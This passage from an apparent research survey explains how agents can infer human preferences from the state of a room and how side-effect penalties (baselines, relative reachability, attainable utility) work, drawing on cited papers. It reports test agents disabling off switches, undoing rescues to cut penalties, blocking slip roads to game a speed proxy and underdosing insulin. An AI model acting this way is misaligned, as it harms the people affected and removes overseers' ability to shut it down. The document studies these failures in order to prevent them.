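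Lindner and colleagues then tried to teach the cheetah two skills for which nobody had written a reward function. In one, the cheetah balances on its front leg while creeping forward, and in the other it makes big leaps. They judged the results by watching videos. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. The similarity method produced nothing like either skill.

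Jumping was harder to recover. From one state, Deep RLSP produced a cheetah that hopped erratically, and it needed fifty states to match the original fairly closely. Lindner and colleagues think the joint speeds explain the difference. In the balancing state they are low, so the cheetah is not halfway through a flip and has probably been trying to balance on one leg. Like a neat row of shoes by the front door, a still, balanced body is improbable unless somebody aimed for it. A cheetah in mid-air at high speed, however, could be partway through many different jumps.

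The reward functions Deep RLSP learned for these skills were safer to follow loosely than to maximise. When Lindner and colleagues trained policies on them for longer, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. This fits Shah's warning against maximising a reward function inferred from a state.

Deep RLSP also needs a simulator that predicts what each action will do. Lindner and colleagues tried to learn the simulator too, but the resulting behaviour did not carry over to the real environment. Even the inverse models, which only had to describe one simple body at a time, were hard to train.

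Some preferences would be hard to infer even with a perfect simulator. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. It is hard to infer from the mess how clean he would like the room to be, because it would look the same if he did not mind.

### Crumbs on the floor

People make inferences of this kind all the time. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, describes an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a phone on it. A visitor might conclude that the receptionist was restless, had little to do and will soon be back. The researchers wanted to know whether people reach such conclusions by reconstructing what happened.

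Forty adults saw pictures of 23 rooms, each drawn as a seven-by-seven grid. Every room had up to three doors, a possible goal in each of three corners, and a pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped on the way to one of the goals. Participants rated how likely it was that the person was heading for each goal and, if the room had several doors, that the person had come in through each one.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues compared these ratings with a Bayesian model that, like RLSP, adds up possible pasts:

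p(door, goal | crumbs) ∝ Σ p(crumbs | path) × p(path | door, goal), over every path

In the model, all doors and goals are equally likely beforehand, and people take efficient routes. The person is also equally likely to drop the crumbs on any square of their path, so if a path of n squares crosses the square where the crumbs were found, the probability of their being dropped there is 1/n. If the efficient paths from the only door to goals A and C both cross that square, but the path to A is 6 squares long and the path to C is 12, then A is twice as likely as C. If no efficient path to goal B crosses it, B is almost ruled out.

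The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. The model's predictions were also uncertain in the rooms where people were unsure. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, reached 0.49, even though Lopez-Brau and colleagues had fitted it to people's ratings.

A close fit does not prove that people reconstruct events, since they might reach the same answers in another way. A second experiment tested this more directly by asking another 40 people to draw the path they thought the person had taken. The shares of drawn paths that started at each door and ended at each goal correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings.

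In a third experiment, 40 people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. Their judgments correlated less with the model, at 0.76, and with only 15 rooms the plausible range was 0.43 to 0.91. People agreed with the model least in the rooms designed to make one answer probable but not certain. They could still attempt the question, whereas RLSP and Deep RLSP assume that one person produced the state.

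Lopez-Brau and colleagues told participants that the person walked straight to one goal and was equally likely to use any door. An observer in a real room has to make their own assumptions about such things, as RLSP does. The experiments show that people combine the assumptions they are given much as Bayes' rule would, but they don't show that people's own assumptions about a stranger's kitchen are accurate. Participants also used the crumbs only as evidence of where the person was going. They did not have to judge whether the person was content to leave crumbs on the floor, which is harder to infer.

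### Ten imagined pasts instead of 300,000

The crumb model is too slow to be a plausible account of how people think. It simulates paths forwards from the doors and discards those that miss the crumbs, which takes more than 300,000 paths for each goal. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that gets similar answers from ten paths.

Chandra and colleagues borrowed the idea from computer graphics. Most of the light that leaves a lamp never reaches the camera, so rendering software traces rays back from the camera until they meet a lamp. Their algorithm likewise traces a person's path back from where an observer sees them. At each step, it picks an earlier position at random, favouring those from which a sensible person would have moved to the current one, and adjusts the path's weight to correct for this bias. It then uses a weighted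 coin toss to decide whether to stop there or go back another step.

In one test by Chandra and colleagues, someone is spelling a word with letter blocks when a fire alarm forces them to leave. The observer has to infer from the abandoned blocks which word it was and which blocks the person touched. Forward simulation sometimes made 1,000 attempts without producing a past that fitted the blocks. The researchers also compared each method's ten-sample answers with the answers backward simulation gave using 1,000 samples, measuring the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. On the blocks, the average distance was 0.36 for backward simulation and 0.99 for forward simulation. Across the main tests, backward simulation's answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people.

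This approach drops two of RLSP's assumptions. It considers pasts of every length, so it doesn't require a guess about how long Alice has been acting, and it allows for the possibility that she was interrupted partway. It could therefore treat moving boxes in a living room as a step towards something else. However, it considers only hypotheses in which the person is pursuing a single goal, and it has to check each goal on a list. Wanting to keep a vase intact while walking past it is not that kind of goal, so the method would need to be extended to recover the preferences that RLSP was designed to find.

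### When there is nothing to see

The evidence in a kept state is often an absence, such as a carpet without footprints. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found that children readily reconstruct someone's actions from the traces that person left. When traces are conspicuously absent, children consider how hard it would have been to hide them.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with upside-down cups. Anyone who lifts a cup full of rice and puts it back will probably leave a few grains on the table, but someone can lift a cup holding a few large rocks without leaving a sign. Suppose that lifting the rice cup leaves visible grains 90% of the time and lifting the rock cup leaves a mark 5% of the time. A clean table is then 10 times as likely if nobody lifted the rice cup as if somebody did. For the rock cup, it is only about 1.05 times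 as likely (1/0.95).

According to Lopez-Brau and colleagues, preschool children understand which actions leave traces. A robot has to get that knowledge from its model of the dynamics.

### Learning where things go from examples

A tidying robot can do without any such model if it has enough examples of where people put things. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, adapted a technique that online shops use to recommend products. They asked 1,284 people online whether they would keep pairs of groceries on the same shelf. Each person rated about 30 of the 179 pairs with a no (0), a maybe (0.5) or a yes (1). The model predicts the missing ratings with

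rating = μ + b(pair) + b(person) + s·t

Here μ is the average rating, b(pair) is how much more or less readily people in general put this pair together, and b(person) is how readily this person puts any two things together. The last term captures individual taste, such as sorting things by use instead of by shape. It multiplies s, a short list of numbers that describes the pair, by t, a short list that describes the person.

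Suppose the first three terms add up to 0.9 for salt and pepper and 0.2 for sweets and vinegar. Someone who keeps salt with pepper is only 0.1 above expectation, so the robot learns little about her. If she keeps sweets with vinegar, the gap is 0.8 and the robot learns a lot. RLSP discounts dust in a similar way. But the collaborative model does not represent why most people's shelves look alike, so if they all leave something in an awkward place because moving it is a nuisance, the model treats that place as normal.

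When the model knew 12 of a person's ratings, it predicted 65% of the others exactly, compared with 50% for a method that always predicted the pair's average. The robot can also use a partly filled shelf as evidence by treating items that stand together as pairs the person rated "yes". In a demonstration, Abdo and colleagues moved the coffee from beside the tea to beside the flour, and the model changed its predictions of where the sugar and the cake mix should go.

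In a test of whole arrangements, 15 people organised 17 groceries on up to six shelves, and the model had to put back items that had been hidden. It misplaced 19% of the hidden items when one was missing and 41% when ten were. Fifteen other people who tried the same task with strangers' shelves misplaced 7% when two items were missing and 33% when ten were, so the task is hard for humans as well. In 25 trials, a real robot saw 15 items on the shelves and had to put away two more. The model chose the correct shelf for 82% of the added items.

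Laying a table takes more than choosing a shelf for each object, because a fork has to go on the correct side of the plate. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, predict the exact position of each object. They asked 75 people to arrange scenes such as a dining table and an office desk in an online simulator, which took each person about five minutes. Their network, NeatNet, compresses a person's arrangements into a short list of numbers and uses it to predict where that person would put things. With only two numbers in the list, left-handed and right-handed people fell into separate groups.

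Kapelyukh and Johns trained NeatNet on data from 67 of these people and tested it on the other eight. It placed a new item on the dining table with an average error of 2.6 centimetres, compared with 10.4 centimetres when using the average position across all the training users. But for the plate, the average position was slightly more accurate than NeatNet's, presumably because nearly everyone puts a plate in the same place.

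The eight test users also scored arrangements for tidiness out of ten, giving NeatNet's reconstructions 8.8 and their own originals 8.5. A gap this small means little with so few people, but some of them did prefer the reconstruction. Kapelyukh and Johns explain that people place objects a little carelessly and that NeatNet uses other people's arrangements to correct the slips. So even a scene someone has just tidied can differ slightly from the one they wanted.

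### Peanut butter on two shelves

More recent robots use language models, which bring general knowledge about household objects. TidyBot (Wu et al., 2023) uses a language model to infer rules for the owner's preferences from an example arrangement, such as keeping shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet. The robot then applies these rules to new objects. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) reports that the examples in TidyBot's dataset came from rules that researchers had written in advance.

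Ramachandruni and Chernova collected arrangements from real people instead. They hired 72 online workers, gave each a pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf, and asked them to arrange six different sets of objects in it. They compared five workers' fridges with fridges filled according to TidyBot-style rules and found that the workers were less consistent from one arrangement to the next. In one of their examples, a person puts the peanut butter on a different shelf on different occasions. A robot that had seen only one of these arrangements would wrongly conclude that the peanut butter always goes on that shelf.

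Their own system, ContextSortLM, uses five earlier arrangements by the same person and what is already on the shelves. A language model derives rules from each arrangement and merges them into a single list that allows an object to have several acceptable places. ContextSortLM put 59% of objects where the person had put them, compared with 44% for a version of TidyBot that used one randomly chosen arrangement.

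Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, raised the figure to 61% on the same data. Their system, APOLLO, trains a small model from scratch for each person and environment, and uses a language model only when the small model's two best guesses are close, which happened for 23% of objects. The small model alone reached 59%, so these systems can learn most of what they learn about a person's shelves without a language model. All the language models in these comparisons were versions of GPT-4, and current ones might do better.

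An exact match is a strict test, because a person may be happy with more than one arrangement. Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 other people to judge how well the systems' arrangements suited each worker's preferences. The raters tolerated most variations in placement, and their rankings showed few significant differences between systems. They objected mainly when an unsuitable item occupied a space meant for a particular purpose, such as the vegetable drawer.

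### Shelves arranged on request

Abdo and colleagues, Kapelyukh and Johns, and Ramachandruni and Chernova all tested their systems on arrangements that people had made at a researcher's request, rather than on homes as found. This makes the data unusually good for learning preferences. The person had placed every object minutes earlier, so inertia had no time to build up. There were also few obstacles to changing the arrangement, because moving an object took a click or a few seconds and no one else lived there.

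A real kitchen also contains objects that somebody put down and never thought about again. Suppose three of the ten objects on a worktop are there by accident. A system that predicted positions perfectly would return all ten to the worktop and score 100%, although the owner would prefer three of them elsewhere. These systems learn where things are, which matches where people want them only if people put them there on purpose.

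The reasons for even a deliberate placement can be hard to tell apart. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four: a place may be practical, convenient out of habit, close to related objects, or where such things normally go. Habit is hard for a robot to act on, because someone who has always kept the scissors in the wrong drawer might welcome a better place, or might be annoyed every time they reached for them in the old one.

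Ramachandruni and Chernova acknowledge that a stray item in the earlier arrangements, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, can mislead ContextSortLM. Collin and Ayub tested a related problem by moving one of five visible objects, or two of ten, to the wrong surface, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. But these errors were random and did not appear in the earlier arrangements that the systems learned from. Errors due to inertia recur, so if nobody ever moves a mug from the worktop, the robot will see it there in every arrangement, and more observations will only make the robot more confident that the mug belongs there.

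Collin and Ayub also tested whether a system can identify objects that should be left out, which the earlier comparison did not score. APOLLO correctly left out 47% of these objects and ContextSortLM 22%. Instead of using human preferences, Collin and Ayub had a language model play characters such as an "exclusionist", who leaves most things unplaced, and then randomly kept only 40% of the objects that the model had left out. They describe the results as a proof of concept and plan to test the system with people.

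A predicted position also doesn't show how much that position matters. RLSP's weights let a robot weigh the harm of breaking a vase against the benefit of saving two steps on the way to the door. A robot that has learned only where the vase usually stands can put it back after moving it, but can't decide whether moving it is worth the risk.

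## Side-effect penalties and the choice of baseline

A robot can protect a vase without working out whether anyone cares about it. It only needs a side-effect penalty, which lowers its reward when it changes its surroundings. RLSP infers which changes matter, whereas a penalty makes change costly from the outset. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such penalties a general form. At each step, the agent receives

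task reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d is the deviation measure and β is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty's weight lets the agent make changes that the task requires. Suppose breaking a vase and breaking some eggs each carry a penalty of 5. An agent that would gain a reward of 2 by walking through the vase goes around it, but one that gets a reward of 50 for making an omelette breaks the eggs. A ban on all irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the agent from making the omelette.

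A badly chosen baseline or measure can make an agent cause harm it would otherwise have avoided. Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworlds to test for this. In two of the three main ones, an agent with no penalty behaves well most of the time.

### The sushi belt

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the state of the environment when the agent begins. This works if the agent is the only source of change. But in the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The deviation penalty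 that led a robot to break the toy train also used the starting state as its baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a formal test in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In the test, the task gives no reward, so only the side-effect term counts. If some policy then scores better than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In the sushi world, an agent with no task would score better by grabbing the dish than by standing still.

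### Putting the vase back

A second baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen.

This baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The agent should take it off and then stop. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline.

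Suppose the penalty is 1 for every step on which the vase differs from the baseline, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent that removes the vase from the belt on step 3 and keeps it off loses 17 over the remaining steps. If it puts the vase back in time for it to break on step 8, it loses only about 5. It has already collected its reward of 50, so it scores higher by letting the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

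### One step at a time

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by using the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for just the last step. The agent is then penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns its reward. On the next step, the vase is off the belt whether or not the agent acts, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction.

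A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. By the time the vase breaks, it would also have broken if the agent had done nothing on the last step. The agent is therefore never penalized for the breakage.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts. After each action, the agent simulates doing nothing from the actual state and from the baseline, then compares the two futures step by step. A difference k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a vase that breaks two steps later and stays broken counts 0.9² = 81% as much as one that breaks at once. The agent needs a model of its environment to run these simulations, just as RLSP needs one to reconstruct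 the past.

### One broken vase or a hundred

The other choice is how to measure the deviation. One option is to ask how hard it is to get from the actual state back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues first define the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = the largest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If the trip takes three steps and γ is 0.99, R is 0.97. If it is impossible, R is 0. The unreachability measure is then

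d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

When γ is 1, this measure is called undiscounted, and only irreversible changes cost anything.

Any irreversible change, even a minor one, gets the maximum penalty of 1. In the box world, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can later push it back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to exactly where it started. Both routes therefore get a penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. Similarly, an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

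Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing the box sideways. Krakovna and colleagues also work through an example with two vases. The four possible states are both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable when both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, for an undiscounted penalty of 1/2, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 3/4.

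By the same count, breaking k vases out of any larger number gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the penalty is 0.999 for ten broken vases and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. This is a weakness of relative reachability: it distinguishes one broken vase from two but barely distinguishes ten from a hundred, partly because it gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which states people most want to keep reachable.

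### Results in three gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with every combination of baseline and measure. They also varied whether the measure was discounted, and whether relative reachability counted only losses, as in the formula above, or gains as well.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Passes | Passes | Fails |
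| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction since the start | Unreachability | Passes | Only if undiscounted | Fails |
| Inaction since the start | Relative reachability | Passes | Only if undiscounted and counting losses alone | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Passes |

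Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always 1 and didn't influence the agent's behavior. Attainable utility, a measure based on how much reward the agent could still earn, did about as well as relative reachability.

With inaction since the start as the baseline, relative reachability passed all three tests if it counted only irreversible losses. The agent could still have put the rescued vase back, so it had lost no options and had nothing to offset. But this version failed a fourth test, where the agent disabled an off switch that would otherwise have ended the episode before it reached its goal. Agents penalized for gaining options as well as losing them left the switch alone, but they had put the vase back on the belt in the earlier test. No version of relative reachability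 with this baseline passed both tests. Krakovna and colleagues report no results for the stepwise baseline on the off switch.

Each agent used whichever of eight β values scored best on a true performance measure hidden from the agent. Each also had a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing. The table therefore shows which combinations can work when tuned well, not how often they would work in a house where nobody can measure true performance.

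### The open front door

Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues recommended against the stepwise baseline. In their counterexample, an agent leaves a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The inaction rollout includes this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. It has to open the door to leave, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once it is outside, the vase will break unless it acts, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. Closing the door takes an extra step and doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

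If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start, then the agent is still indoors in that baseline, with the door shut and the vase intact. It can avoid the penalty by closing the door. This is also offsetting, but people want it here because the broken vase would be a by-product of going to the shop. In the conveyor belt example, rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task.

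Krakovna and colleagues propose using this baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent the unwanted kind of offsetting. The agent would receive a reward at every step the vase is intact, instead of once for removing it from the belt. In their survey of such penalties, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real side effects. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of completing the task, and protecting only those from offsetting.

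### A machine that was never switched on

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had earlier proposed comparing the world with one in which the AI never switched on. That world differs from one in which the AI is on but does nothing, because people may react to its presence. To make the comparison meaningful, they imagine sending the switch-on signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They also suggest hiding the machine in a sealed box so nobody can see whether it is active.

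They worried that almost any action changes the future. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election and serves apricots instead of biscuits. The voter switches candidate and decides the result. A comparison between what happened and what would otherwise have happened counts this as an enormous effect. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare probabilities. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and set the penalty to

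R = max over w of |P(w | on) − P(w | off)|

where w is a possible combination of their values. Nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, so they hardly change the probabilities and cost almost nothing. If the AI took over the world, many of these measurements would change predictably.

The survey by Lindner and colleagues also favours comparing probabilities. In an environment so sensitive that every movement leads to a very different future, comparing single futures penalises all movement. Either the agent freezes or the penalty is too weak to prevent real damage.

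But comparing probabilities can miss a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues describe a visitor who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want a robot to let this happen when it would have happened anyway, and to leave the vase intact the other 90% of the time. A robot could instead always stop the visitor but break the vase itself on one visit in ten. The vase would still break 10% of the time, so comparing probabilities would show no difference. To detect the side effect, the robot would have to know what this particular visitor was about to do, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that out except in a simulation.

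### When doing nothing crashes the car

Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a cleaning robot, but not for an agent driving a car. On a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, the stepwise baseline then contains a wrecked car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. A baseline of inaction since the start has the same problem if the agent took the wheel while the car was moving.

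In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline should represent what happens by default and need not be safe, because the agent does not cause the bad outcomes that would have occurred without it. This is convincing in the sushi example but less so in the car example, where an agent that lets go of the wheel is surely responsible for the crash. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody switched the AI on, handles the car better because a person would probably have been driving. But the agent must then predict how that person would have driven.

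The baseline can also be a default such as following the road, though it is hard to define one that suits every task. Experts could write a safe policy by hand, but this is slow and not always feasible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) discusses Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to use an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares each action with a "minimal-authority safe default", which serves the same intent but commits the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. For an agent about to send an email, this might mean saving a draft. A contract fixes the default in advance so that the operator cannot later pick one that makes the agent's action look harmless.

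Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace inaction with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. They start from a proxy, a reward function that tracks what people want as long as the agent behaves normally. In their traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. An agent that maximised average speed used its cars to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract

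λ × √χ², with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²)

Here χ² measures how far the agent's visits to each state, and its actions there, differ from the reference policy's. σ is the spread of the proxy reward, and ρ is the proxy reward's correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. The weight is 0.8σ when ρ is 0.6 and 0.31σ when ρ is 0.95, because the agent needs less restraint when the proxy is better.

They compared this with the more common method, which keeps the agent's choice of action in each state close to the reference policy's. The table gives the true reward for each penalty at its best weight. Numbers closer to zero are better.

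| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Blood glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Penalty on different states and actions visited | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In the glucose task, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. If an agent always gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy, each action differs only slightly from the reference, but the differences add up and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states themselves detects this shift in glucose.

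With a reference policy as the baseline, the agent no longer has to preserve the state it found, but it has to stay within the range of what people ordinarily do. This solves the problem of the crash, since ordinary drivers steer. It also carries over people's faults. If they often spill coffee, the agent can spill it with little penalty. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove applies only to agents that stay within the states the reference policy visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that outside those states, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

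The agent often has only a learned imitation of the reference policy, which weakens the penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that this penalty rules out only actions the imitator has learned the person would never take. It proposes a pessimistic imitator, which also rules out actions the person might never take and requests help when uncertain.

### What the penalty assumes about people

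A side-effect penalty is based on the assumption that departures from the baseline are usually bad. It does not use a likelihood ratio, so it does not depend on whether people would have changed things if they had wanted to. A robot that trims a neighbour's uncut hedge receives the same penalty whether the neighbour likes the hedge tall or cannot afford a contractor.

Relative reachability can work with a weaker assumption. If the undiscounted measure counts only losses, it gives no penalty for trimming a hedge, because the hedge grows back, but it would penalize digging the hedge up for good. Even a neighbour who dislikes his hedge may want to decide for himself whether to remove it, so it is often reasonable to keep his options open without knowing whether he is content.

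Marklund and colleagues give three reasons to expect a good future if nobody deploys an agent. People have already improved their surroundings, they will go on improving them, and evolution has fitted their preferences to conditions such as the oxygen in the air. In a simple grid model, they put the value of this future at 7.8, compared with 0 for one unrelated to human preferences. About 4.1 of this comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from what they would do next. The exact split depends on numbers chosen for illustration, but it shows the problem with using the starting state as a baseline. Penalizing changes from that state protects past improvements but gives the agent a reason to block future ones. Unlike RLSP, a side-effect penalty also discourages a robot from removing oxygen from the air.

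The assumption is weaker where changes differ greatly in how much harm they do. In their survey, Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more harmless waste. Raising β far enough would make the AI shut the plant down, and lowering it would still allow the toxic waste. A penalty on all change would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

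Starting with a high β and lowering it until the agent does something useful is also risky. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might leave the agent doing nothing, and the next might take it straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the agent is running, with guarantees on how often violations occur.

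The assumption fails when the default is a disaster. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, it hits in the world where nobody switched on the AI, so a low-impact AI would refuse to help deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein's workaround uses two AIs that each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each acts as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss and its own coordinate would have little effect. Together they deflect the asteroid. But this works only because people already know they want the asteroid gone and can build an exception for it.

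## Penalties based on what an agent could still achieve

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so an agent is penalised as much for making a state nobody wants unreachable as for doing the same to a useful one. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, contrasts making one paperclip, which leaves an agent able to do many other things with its remaining energy, with turning the planet into paperclips, which does not.

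### A vase and a window

The designer gives the agent a task reward and several auxiliary rewards, which describe goals the agent keeps track of but does not pursue. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, score each action a in state s as

task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of auxiliary reward i the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then tried to maximize that reward. Both sums run over all the auxiliary rewards, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a share of what the agent could have earned after a no-op.

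Suppose a robot is about to pass a vase on its way to the purple door. One auxiliary reward is for putting flowers in the vase and the other for standing at the window. After a no-op, the robot could earn 10 from either. Stepping through the vase lowers the flower total to 2 and raises the window total to 11, because the robot is now closer to the window. These changes add up to 9, which is divided by the combined no-op total of 20 to give a penalty of 0.45. Stepping around the vase changes each total by only 0.5, so its penalty is 1/20 = 0.05. If the direct route is worth 1 unit of task reward and the detour 0.9, and the penalty is multiplied by λ = 0.67, the direct step scores 0.70 and the detour 0.87, so the robot goes around. If λ were below 0.25, it would break the vase.

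The formula penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can keep earning every auxiliary reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But the formula also penalises harmless gains, such as getting closer to the window.

### Random goals

Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, giving each state a score between 0 and 1. These rewards contain no information about what people want, but they can still protect it because different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs something the machine makes. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the one people want.

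If a random goal gives a random score to each of the four states of the two vases from the previous section, the best of the four scores averages 0.80. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, and the better of those averages 0.67. Breaking a vase therefore lowers the average best achievable score by a sixth, even though nobody has told the agent anything about vases.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, usually with 30 random rewards. An agent without a penalty pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world avoided all three. It also did not put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Five random rewards were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner.

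A version without a model failed the off-switch test. The agent could disable the switch at either of the first two steps, so waiting one step hardly reduced what it could earn. With the discount that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step was 1 before scaling, but it would have been 250 if the comparison had been with an actual shutdown. The agent with a model avoided this mistake by simulating several more steps of inaction.

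Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed them all with AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains. So the results are better evidence for those two choices than for measuring attainable reward. AUP's main practical advantage is that it needs estimates for only a few goals, while relative reachability compares every pair of states.

### When random goals are not enough

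In a larger world, random scores are much less sensitive to a loss. If an agent can reach 1,000 states, the best random score averages 0.999, and if breaking a vase halves that number, the best score still averages 0.998. The owner might care a great deal about the vase, but an agent with random goals could nearly always find another state that scored almost as well. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals related to the agent's work, such as handling vases or cleaning, which it could learn in earlier training.

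AUP also gives little protection to an arrangement that the agent could easily restore. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove a limit on the penalty for reversible changes. Suppose an agent can get from one state to another and back in three steps each way. At the discount used in the gridworlds, and for any reward that scores states from 0 to 1, the change can lower the discounted total the agent could achieve by at most about 3, out of a possible 250. AUP would therefore give a robot only a very small penalty for moving a chair away from the window where someone always keeps it. RLSP might infer from the chair's position that the owner wanted it there.

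The auxiliary totals also describe only what the agent itself could achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both AUP and the future-task method described below on these grounds. For example, a robot with a key may keep all its own options after locking a resident out of her study.

### SafeLife

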